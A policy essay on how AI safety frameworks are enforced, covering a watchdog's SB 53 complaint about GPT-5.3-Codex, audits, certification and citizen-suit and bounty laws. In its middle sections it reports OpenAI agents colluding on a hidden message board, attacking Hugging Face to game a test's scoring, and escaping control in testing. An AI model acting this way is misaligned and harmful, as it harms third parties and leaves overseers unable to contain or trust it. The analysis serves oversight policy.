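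In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, tried to find a breach of SB 53 and get it punished. On 5 February, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

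OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model could do this, but chose the rating as a precaution because the model had passed all three of its warning tests. In one of them, the model completed 80 percent of the attack scenarios on simulated networks, up from 53 percent for its predecessor. Sam Altman also announced the rating on X, as Fortune (2026) reported.

For a model rated High in cyber capability, OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers and, for "large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment. The misalignment safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53.

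Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that it was "confident" it had complied. The company argued that the framework required the misalignment safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in testing, and that internal experts agreed.

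But OpenAI also admitted in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any High cyber model used internally needed the safeguards, however autonomous it was. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

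California's attorney general took no public position on the complaint. His office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

### What the watchdog could establish

The Midas Project had no access to OpenAI's internal records, but the company had published enough to support much of the complaint:

| Question | What public documents contained | What outsiders could not see |
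|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI treat the model as High? | Yes, in the system card and in Altman's post | Nothing that matters here |
| Did the framework require misalignment safeguards? | The list of safeguards has no autonomy condition, but the description of the risk beside it mentions autonomy | What OpenAI meant when it wrote the clause |
| Were adequate safeguards in place? | OpenAI wrote that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks | Internal assessments and any undisclosed safeguards |
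| Could the model act alone for long periods? | OpenAI's indirect tests had not shown it, but OpenAI had no robust test | Full test results and the experts' reasoning |

The Midas Project's reading of the framework seems somewhat better. Long-range autonomy has its own entry, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if the model also has High capability in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity clause adds little. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the safeguards. In OpenAI's favour, the framework describes the danger as a model that can both act autonomously and get around the company's controls, and it would be odd to require protection against a danger the model could not pose.

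The last row of the table is harder to settle. In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's testing centre had seen the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. Neither observation proves that the model met the framework's definition, and outsiders could not run OpenAI's internal tests to check.

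OpenAI might have a partial defence even if a court preferred the Midas Project's reading. SB 53 excuses a developer's inaccurate statements about complying with its framework if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. But that exception doesn't cover the developer's separate duty to follow the framework.

The July attack on Hugging Face strengthened the group's case against OpenAI's later models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models*, quoted the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy". Johnston also thought the model had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But one test for that level requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and he acknowledged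 that the flaws used in the attack might not qualify. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical.

In September the group made a new complaint, based on the separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI had published in May. This framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), the Midas Project could find no published tiers for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was complying with the law. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no separate assessment for loss of control.

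This complaint depends less on interpretation than the one in February, because anyone can check whether a system card contains a risk tier. But OpenAI could have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, and only someone with access to its records could tell whether it did.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Researchers have also used public documents to check many companies at once. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments to the Biden administration, which most of the companies made in 2023. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do.

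The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its published documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The researchers counted only material the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks and press reports.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first signatories, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

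Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all the points, about 8 of a possible 48, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had agreed to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and a company may have good reason to keep its defences against theft secret. Some signatories also did little model development, so the promise hardly applied to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledged these limits and recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business and come with evidence the public can verify.

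Conversely, a high score does not mean that a company behaves safely. OpenAI scored highest, and within two years its agents had broken into another company. The scores mostly measure how well companies document their safety work, which is still useful to know. The study also could not show whether the commitments changed companies' conduct or the companies would have done the same things anyway.

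### What investigators learned from inside

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that outsiders mostly know only what companies choose to disclose about their frontier models. Researchers can buy a car and take it apart, but they cannot do that with an unreleased model. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what better access can add.

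Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman on 3 August 2026 about the attack. The letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) relied on press reports and Hugging Face's account. It described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test OpenAI was using to evaluate the agents.

METR reached a different conclusion later that month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring system worked. It also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a report on the same day, as did OpenAI.

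These details affect what OpenAI should fix. If agents attack to get an answer key, a developer might reduce the danger by storing the key elsewhere. If agents that should be isolated can coordinate through a hidden message board, the developer also has to find and close the channels between them. Outsiders could hardly have learned about the board from Hugging Face's records alone.

But METR and Redwood investigated after the harm, when OpenAI had a strong interest in cooperating. An investigation after an attack also cannot show whether a developer keeps its promises in an ordinary month. Evaluators can check that only if they are inside the company before anything goes wrong.

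In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. An embedded evaluator could have answered several of the questions that the Midas Project could not, such as which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex had and how OpenAI's experts judged its autonomy. It is unclear whether evaluators have started work on these terms at either company. OpenAI has also said that selected safety organisations will test Astra, but they could do so without seeing whether OpenAI follows its own rules.

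The value of embedded evaluators will depend heavily on their contracts. If a developer can end the contract at will, evaluators who report an embarrassing breach risk losing their access, and those who want to stay may soften their reports. A developer could reduce this problem by committing to a fixed term and letting evaluators publish their conclusions without its approval, apart from details that would help attackers. Otherwise, customers will struggle to tell whether a quiet evaluator has found no breach or is not free to report one.

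### Audits that the law requires

Illinois's SB 315 will make access partly a legal duty from 2028, when large developers will have to get an independent audit every year. The requirement will cover even companies that would never invite evaluators in. An auditor is also more likely than a watchdog to notice that a company has quietly stopped keeping a promise, since the auditor can ask for records of each test.

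A developer might release several models between annual audits, however, and a report that it skipped a biological test on one of them could arrive months after criminals had started using that model. Audits could still deter a developer that expected to be penalized or lose customers, but they could not stop the release.

It is also uncertain who will be able to do this monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a response to a policy plan from OpenAI, objected that third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks rely on methods, measurements and certified assessors that do not yet exist and would probably take years to develop. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran a promised test. Judging whether the test could have revealed a dangerous ability is much harder, and two competent auditors might disagree.

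California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits required by state law, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct to the agency. A register like this makes it easier to identify dishonest auditors, but it does not stop a developer from looking for a lenient one, such as an auditor that has never failed a client.

### Gujarat's experiment with independent auditors

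An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this conflict of interest matters. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to submit yearly environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

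- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the factory.
- Independent technical staff measured pollution again at a random sample of the factories soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from their chimneys. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

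The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The same auditors reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones, which suggests that incentives caused the false reports more than a few dishonest people did. Average factory emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

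The second result is especially relevant to credibility because better audits changed the factories' behavior as well as the auditors' reports. But the factories had reason to fear an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator could close a plant and had a record of punishing extreme polluters. An accurate audit of a frontier developer would probably have less effect if the attorney general ignored it or the maximum fine was trivial.

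Pollution is also much easier to measure than a model's danger. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a numerical limit. Repeating a developer's test may require the unreleased model, expensive computing power and a specialist in biological weapons, and the result can change with the wording of a question. Repeat checks would work best for simple facts, such as whether a test took place and whether the published result matches the company's records.

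Random assignment is harder too. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditing firms. There are only a handful of large frontier developers, and many of the people qualified to audit them have worked for one or hope to. A state could exclude auditors with recent ties to a developer, but it might have only two or three left to choose from. Auditors would also need strong security, because one with access to several developers' models would be an attractive target for spies.

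Central payment has fewer of these problems. A state could charge each large developer a fee and use the money to pay auditors, so that no developer could reward a favourable report. The experiment does not show how much central payment would achieve alone, because the researchers tested the changes largely as a package.

### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. In return, a certified developer could not be held liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, when customers misused its models. Several certifiers would compete, which Ball hopes would produce better methods than a single government regulator could develop.

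The exchange would weaken one kind of private enforcement to strengthen another. If a criminal used a certified model to steal someone's savings, the victim could no longer sue the developer for failing to prevent the misuse. In return, a specialist would have examined the developer before anyone was hurt. That could be a good trade for the public, since injured people often struggle to prove that a skipped test caused their loss. The developer's protection from such lawsuits would not obviously cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, in which no customer misused anything.

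Whether developers would join depends on how much they fear being sued. Suppose a developer expects to lose $20 million a year to lawsuits over misuse. It would accept a certifier whose standards cost $15 million a year to meet, but would prefer one whose standards cost $5 million if both certificates gave the same protection. The government would therefore have to stop certifiers from attracting clients by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but much would depend on whether officials had the expertise to recognise a weak certifier.

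California's SB 813 proposed a similar scheme. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the attorney general license private regulators and shielded developers that met the regulators' standards from tort claims over harmful uses of their systems. A Senate committee did not advance that version. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, criticised it in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, comparing the private regulators to the credit rating agencies that approved risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The Gujarat results also suggest that the comparison is apt to the extent that developers choose who certifies them.

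In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht is sympathetic to the general approach but raises three objections. The most serious is that a developer that believes it is about to release a world-changing system may care little about lawsuits that would take years, so protection from them gives it no reason to stay certified. A private certifier could not stop the release, so the government would still need staff able to recognise the danger and intervene. It might fail to keep those staff if private bodies did most of the everyday work.

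Leicht also worries that national security concerns could lead a government to exempt its favoured developers from certification to protect secrets, or to demand such strict security from certifiers that only a few could afford to compete. Finally, the plan gives legislators a reason to keep liability law harsh and unpredictable, because developers would have little to gain from certification if the ordinary rules were tolerable.

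The first objection also applies to ordinary lawsuits. It is a good reason not to rely on certification for the most dangerous decisions, but a weaker reason to reject certification for common kinds of misuse, where developers do worry about money.

### From a finding to a penalty

A monitor that finds a breach still needs someone to act on it. In the earlier example, with chances of 0.5 for detection, 0.4 for pursuit and 0.6 for proof, the developer faced a 12 percent chance of a penalty. If an embedded evaluator raised the chances of detection and proof to 0.9 each, the overall chance would rise to about 32 percent. But even a perfect evaluator could not raise it above 40 percent if officials pursued only four in ten of the breaches they knew about.

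Officials acted much faster on the Hugging Face attack than they appear to have on the Midas Project's complaint. The 15 attorneys general wrote their letter within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement that its agents were responsible. They told the company to preserve 11 categories of evidence, not to retaliate against whistleblowers, and to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks. Six of the 15 were among the eight who sued OpenAI in October, mostly over harm to users. An attack on a named company is easier to explain to voters than a missing safeguard, and officials could respond to it without first interpreting an ambiguous table.

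California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was not among the 15, but he sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major developer had identified.

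The case rests on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, the same theories the four nonprofits had used four days earlier. One reason may be that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cited a Politico report that the attack fell outside the statute's disclosure and enforcement rules. If so, an auditor who checked only OpenAI's compliance with those rules could have missed the most serious AI incident of the year.

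The state also had evidence that a watchdog could not have demanded. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Whether the Midas Project's complaints influenced the decision to sue is unclear, but the lawsuit depends much more on the attack and on OpenAI's own disclosures.

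Companies can also subpoena watchdogs. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reported that OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and Johnston personally in 2025, during its legal fight with Musk. Johnston said he would happily have told the company that Musk did not fund him, but that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. A company may legitimately ask whether a rival is paying its critics. But former employees who fear that a watchdog will have to hand over their names are less likely to contact it, and the watchdog then loses its best source of inside evidence.

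Hadfield describes a way for findings to have some consequences without a lawsuit. In 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models with the government before deploying them, and confidentially disclose how they had tested them and what risks they knew about. Businesses that bought an unregistered model would face penalties. If an evaluator found a serious danger, officials could suspend the registration and customers would have to stop using the model, perhaps within hours. But this only works if the model has customers. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was still unreleased, and suspending its registration would not have stopped OpenAI from testing it.

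## What have citizen suits and bounties achieved in other fields?

American legislatures have given private people more power to enforce the law against polluters, fraudsters and companies that collect fingerprints than any state gives them against frontier developers. The results of these laws give some idea of what a right to enforce safety frameworks might achieve. The laws differ most in what a successful plaintiff earns and how far the government can control the suit.

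| | Clean Water Act | False Claims Act | Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1972 | 1863, strengthened in 1986 | 2008 |
| Who can sue | People whose interests the pollution harms | People who know of a fraud on the federal government | People whose fingerprints, face scans or similar data a company handled unlawfully |
| What the winner gets | A court order and legal fees | 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, and legal fees | $1,000 or $5,000, a court order and legal fees |
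| Government's control | Can block the suit by prosecuting first | Can take over the suit or seek its dismissal | None |

### Citizen suits under the Clean Water Act

A factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, which limits how much of each pollutant it may release. The factory must measure its discharges and report them to the regulator, and the reports are public. An environmental group can therefore find a violation by comparing the reported discharges with the permit's limits, and courts rarely let a factory argue that its own measurements were wrong. Outsiders can check few of the promises in an AI safety framework this easily.

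Since the reports largely make it possible to detect and prove violations, citizens mainly help by taking violators to court. Senator Philip Hart argued for citizen suits because federal authorities had the legal power to stop the pollution of Lake Superior but were not using it, while the people who cared most had no such power.

A plaintiff must give 60 days' notice to the company, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency, and cannot sue if either government is already diligently prosecuting the violation in court. If the plaintiff wins, the judge can order the company to stop and can fine it up to about $68,000 a day for each violation. The fine goes to the US Treasury, but the judge can also make the company pay the plaintiff's lawyers. The main incentives to sue are therefore the plaintiff's cause and the lawyers' hope of recovering their fees. Rosser and Perkins (2022)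 note in *Supplement or Supplant?* that nearly every major federal environmental statute since the 1970s has a similar provision.

No official annual count of these suits exists. There are probably between several dozen and a few hundred a year, while tens of thousands of facilities hold their own permits.

The Laidlaw case, in which the US Supreme Court accepted the standing of people who had stopped using a South Carolina river, illustrates how such a suit works. Laidlaw exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. When Friends of the Earth gave notice in 1992, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state and Laidlaw settled for $100,000 as the notice period ran out. A federal judge decided that the state's suit was not diligent prosecution and let Friends of the Earth go ahead with its own.

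Only 13 of the mercury violations came after the group sued. The suit may have caused the improvement, but Laidlaw had promised the state that it would try to comply, and had been experimenting for years with ways to remove mercury. The judge fined the company $405,800, although he found that it had gained about $1.1 million by breaking its permit. He thought the fine and the legal costs together would be a sufficient deterrent.

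### Do citizens add to public enforcement or replace it?

*Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010) found that citizen suits led regulators to monitor more but to impose significantly fewer sanctions. Comparing places with many suits to places with few would not isolate this effect, because groups may sue most where regulators are weakest. The paper tried to avoid this problem by using differences between courts that affect private suits but should not otherwise affect regulators.

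The increase in monitoring makes sense if officials use citizens' notices to decide where to look. Officials may then leave the punishment to the citizen and spend their time elsewhere. Suppose a state would have penalized 20 of every 100 violators on its own. If citizens win penalties against 15 and the state then penalizes only 10 others, the total rises by 5, to 25. Crediting the citizens with all 15 would overstate their contribution threefold. If the state had instead cut its own cases to 5, the total would have stayed at 20.

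Langpap and Shimshack's result concerns what regulators do, not how much companies pollute. More monitoring could improve compliance even if the number of penalties stayed the same. But the result is a reason to doubt the assumption, in the earlier calculations with several enforcers, that an attorney general would try just as hard after citizens gained the right to sue.

Defence lawyers' main complaint is that citizens are taking over a job Congress gave mostly to the government. Rosser and Perkins argue that recent court decisions have let citizen suits go beyond their intended role. In 2022, for instance, a federal appeals court in Boston held that a state's administrative penalty proceeding blocks a citizen's claim for penalties but not a claim for an injunction. A company that has agreed on a clean-up with the state may then have to defend that agreement in court. *When Are Clean Water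 Act Citizen Suits Precluded by Government Enforcement Actions?* (Neuman and Knight, 2000) had already described citizen suits as another layer of complexity in a system that divides power between federal and state officials.

*The Diminished Need for Citizen Suits to Enforce the Clean Water Act* went further, arguing that citizen suits were needed less and pointing to the data that permit holders must collect and report. But regulators do not always act on the data they have. Reisinger, Dougherty and Moser (2010), in *Environmental Enforcement and the Limits of Cooperative Federalism*, asked whether citizen suits could make up for weak state enforcement. Laidlaw's arrangement with South Carolina suggests that citizen suits sometimes can.

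### The limit on suing over past violations

In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the US Supreme Court made citizen suits much less useful against violations that have already stopped. Gwaltney, a Virginia meatpacker, repeatedly exceeded its permit limits between 1981 and 1984. Its last reported violation was in May 1984. Two environmental groups sued a few weeks later, and a trial judge fined the company almost $1.3 million.

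The Supreme Court held that citizens can sue only if they allege in good faith that the violation is continuing or keeps recurring. It relied on the statute's wording, which refers to a polluter alleged "to be in violation". It also reasoned that the 60 days' notice lets the company make the suit unnecessary by complying, and that the notice would be pointless if citizens could sue over violations that had ended.

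The rule encourages companies to fix problems quickly, but it also lets a company violate its permit until a notice arrives, then comply and avoid a penalty in a citizen suit. The government can still fine the company for the earlier violations. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let citizens sue over past violations if there is evidence that the company repeated them.

If a citizen-suit law for frontier AI had the same limit, a plaintiff seeking a penalty for a skipped test would need evidence that the developer was likely to skip another. She would already need such evidence to get an injunction in California.

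### Bounties for exposing fraud

Unlike pollution reports, which are public, evidence of fraud is usually inside the company. The False Claims Act therefore pays people to reveal it through qui tam suits, in which a private person, called a relator, sues on the government's behalf for a share of any money recovered.

The relator files her complaint secretly, and the Justice Department has at least 60 days to investigate. It can then take over the case or leave the relator to continue alone. A company that loses pays three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. The relator normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the government takes over and 25 to 30 percent if it does not.

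The totals below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*. They include court judgments that companies have appealed and not yet paid.

| | Year to September 2025 | October 1986 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qui tam suits filed | 1,297 | 18,253 |
| Other new matters | 401 | 7,573 |
| Qui tam settlements and judgments, government pursued the case | $3.05 billion | $53.1 billion |
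| Qui tam settlements and judgments, government declined | $2.29 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Settlements and judgments without a relator | $1.55 billion | $24.7 billion |
| Awards to relators | $0.33 billion | $10.0 billion |

The number of suits and the total recovered both set records, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. But about $2.8 billion of that total is uncertain because it came from three health-care verdicts that are on appeal, according to Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The largest verdict, against the drug maker Janssen, accounts for $1.6 billion of the $2.29 billion in cases the government declined to join. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, a review by a group that supports whistleblowers, says the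 pending appeals also explain why relators received only about 6 percent of that year's qui tam total. Their share since 1986 is about 16 percent.

Relators do much better when the Justice Department joins their suits. It has historically joined about a quarter of qui tam suits or fewer, yet those cases account for 87 percent of the money recovered through qui tam since 1986. This is partly because the department picks strong cases, and partly because it has investigators and can demand documents before trial. But a refusal to join does not always mean the case is weak. *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (Engstrom 2013) found that the department's decisions also depended on its resources and on the defendant's identity and corporate power.

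### Who files the suits?

Bounties attract people besides insiders with a troubled conscience. Stanford Law School's *David Freeman Engstrom on Qui Tam* reports that Engstrom studied more than 4,000 qui tam suits from 1986 to 2011 and found that "professional" relators, who file repeatedly and often investigate from outside, brought nearly a fifth of all suits. In *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, Engstrom (2012) found that repeat relators won less often than first-time ones but recovered much more when they did win, and he mostly rejected critics' claim that they made the system inefficient.

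*Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (Tushnet, 2012) highlights Engstrom's finding that business rivals, by contrast, often succeeded but won small amounts, perhaps because the suit was one tactic in a larger commercial dispute. A rival that sues a frontier developer might likewise care more about delaying a product than about the penalty.

The latest growth in suits seems to come partly from outsiders who use AI to search public data for signs of fraud. TAF Coalition reports that the Justice Department appears to attribute the growth to these "data miners". The department's figures are consistent with this, since about 70 percent of the increase in suits between 2024 and 2025 came from outside health care and defence, the two fields where relators have traditionally recovered the most. If developers had to publish standardized records of their tests, outsiders could search those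 too.

### How much of the money is due to relators?

Qui tam suits have produced 71 percent of the money in the department's table since 1986. That figure is an upper limit on the relators' contribution, because the government might have found some of the frauds without them and did much of the work in most of the successful cases. A cautious lower limit is the $7.9 billion from suits the government declined to join, since it knew about those frauds and had chosen not to pursue them itself. Excluding 2025, which has unresolved appeals, lowers that limit to about $5.6 billion.

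The true figure is probably well above the lower limit, since relators' evidence started many of the cases the government then won. TAF Coalition asked the same question in *What would government FCA enforcement recoveries look like without qui tams?*, but nobody can observe the answer directly. The number of matters that began without a relator fell from 340 in 1987 to 61 in 2002, while qui tam suits rose from 31 to 319. Officials may have cut back because relators were bringing them enough work, or relators may have reached the same frauds first. By 2023 the number without a relator had risen to 506, so relators have not permanently displaced the government's own investigations.

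Money recovered is also a poor measure of compliance, because a law that deterred all fraud would recover nothing. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis instead examined what happened to Medicare spending after whistleblowers exposed particular kinds of overbilling. He estimated that settlements worth about $1.9 billion led to savings roughly ten times as large, because providers stopped submitting the claims. This is some of the best evidence that private enforcement changes behaviour. However, the estimate covers the combined effect of whistleblowers and the Justice Department, and only for a few types of fraud that were large enough to show up in the data.

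Even the record recoveries are small relative to the government's budget. TAF Coalition calculated that recoveries from qui tam suits in 2025, including money under appeal, equaled 0.076 percent of federal spending. Nobody knows the total amount of fraud, so we can't tell what fraction relators catch.

### The constitutional challenge

Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, sued her employer in 2019, alleging that it used false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare. The government did not join the suit. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that relators, the private individuals who bring such suits on the government's behalf, wield so much government power that the president must appoint them.

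The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 1 September 2026 in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*. The judges reasoned that a relator does not hold a government office because her role ends with her case, she gets no regular pay, and only the government can replace her. Four other appeals courts agree, according to Crowell's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality*.

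The Eleventh Circuit sent two other arguments back to the trial judge: that the president has too little control over relators, and that only the president may enforce the law for the United States. Janssen has raised similar objections in the Third Circuit. Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate* reports that two of the three judges there asked why the challenge was not limited to cases the government had declined. A ruling on that narrower ground would let relators keep reporting fraud but stop them from pursuing cases without the government. Three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about qui tam suits. Those doubts concern the powers of the US president, so they would threaten a federal bounty for AI violations more than a state one.

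Relators already depend on the government more than their right to sue suggests. Brook Jackson, who had worked for a company running some of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, brought a qui tam suit challenging the trials' scientific integrity. The government first declined to join the case but later stepped in and asked the judge to dismiss it, partly because her claims conflicted with federal health policy. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C* (2026), decided on 13 November. Courts must grant such requests in all but the most exceptional cases. The government's power to end these suits removes much of the protection they might otherwise offer against a later government that is friendlier to the industry.

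### Paying for tips at the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers but does not let them sue for the underlying violation. Since 2010, a person whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC collects. In the year to September 2024, the SEC awarded about $255 million to 47 people. It received nearly 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people.

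This arrangement mainly helps officials detect and prove violations. It avoids unfounded private suits, but officials still decide which tips to pursue. An employee who knows that a developer skipped a safety test could earn a reward only if the developer had broken securities law, for example by lying to investors about the test.

The SEC also bars companies from using contracts to stop people from reporting to it. A reward does little good if potential whistleblowers believe claiming it would breach their contracts. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company's agreements unlawfully discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

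### Fingerprints in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to explain why it is collecting a person's fingerprint or face scan and to get their written consent. If the company negligently breaks these rules, the person can claim $1,000 or their actual loss, whichever is larger. For a reckless or intentional violation, the minimum is $5,000. Lawyers can combine thousands of claims in a class action.

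For almost seven years after the act passed, few people sued under it. Suits multiplied after the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* in 2019. A theme park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass, and the court let his mother sue on his behalf without showing any harm beyond the violation of his rights. *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (Goldberg and Hansen, 2025), the Progressive Policy Institute paper that called private suits "vigilante actions", cites an industry group's count of 9 cases in the year before the ruling, 134 in the year after and more than 200 in the year after that.

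A 2023 ruling then greatly increased the potential damages. In *Cothron v. White Castle*, a manager at the hamburger chain complained that she had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay slips and use the company's computers. The Illinois Supreme Court decided four to three that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated it could owe $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former employees. The court replied that judges could award less and asked the legislature to reconsider the law.

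White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, a tiny fraction of what it had estimated it could owe. That August, Illinois amended the act so that a person can recover only once when the same company repeatedly collects the same kind of data in the same way. Under this limit, the maximum for 9,500 negligent violations is about $9.5 million. The amendment also allowed electronic signatures, which makes consent easy to obtain. Federal trial judges disagreed at first about whether the new limit applied to existing cases.

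### Did companies comply, withdraw or pay?

All three happened, though nobody seems to have measured how often. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to Illinois users over its system for recognizing faces in photos. In 2021 it then shut the system down worldwide and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. The settlement probably contributed, but the Federal Trade Commission had also imposed conditions on Facebook's use of facial recognition in 2019, and the company cited broader public concern and uncertain regulation.

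The clearest change came from a suit that the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups brought against Clearview AI under an Illinois law on data collection. Clearview had copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a database for its facial-recognition AI. In a 2022 settlement, it agreed to stop offering the database to most private companies nationwide. It also agreed not to offer it to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

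Other companies withheld products or features only in Illinois. Sony would not sell its robotic dog there because it recognizes faces, and Google disabled a feature of its home cameras that identifies familiar visitors. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether Illinois residents wanted the products. The act allowed both companies to offer them with consent, so they seem to have decided that the legal risk was not worth taking.

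Ordinary employers had the easier option of having workers sign a form, which Illinois lawyers now routinely recommend. But a signature may change little if workers have no real choice about using the fingerprint scanner, so even full compliance would not prove that the act had protected much privacy.

Texas offers a rough comparison. Its 2009 biometric law restricts similar conduct, but only the attorney general can enforce it. The state first sued under it in February 2022, seven years after private suits began in Illinois. The defendant was Facebook's parent company, Meta, which settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois. Texas may have benefited from evidence and publicity that the Illinois suits produced, in which case private enforcement deserves some of the credit for the settlement.

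### The Progressive Policy Institute's case

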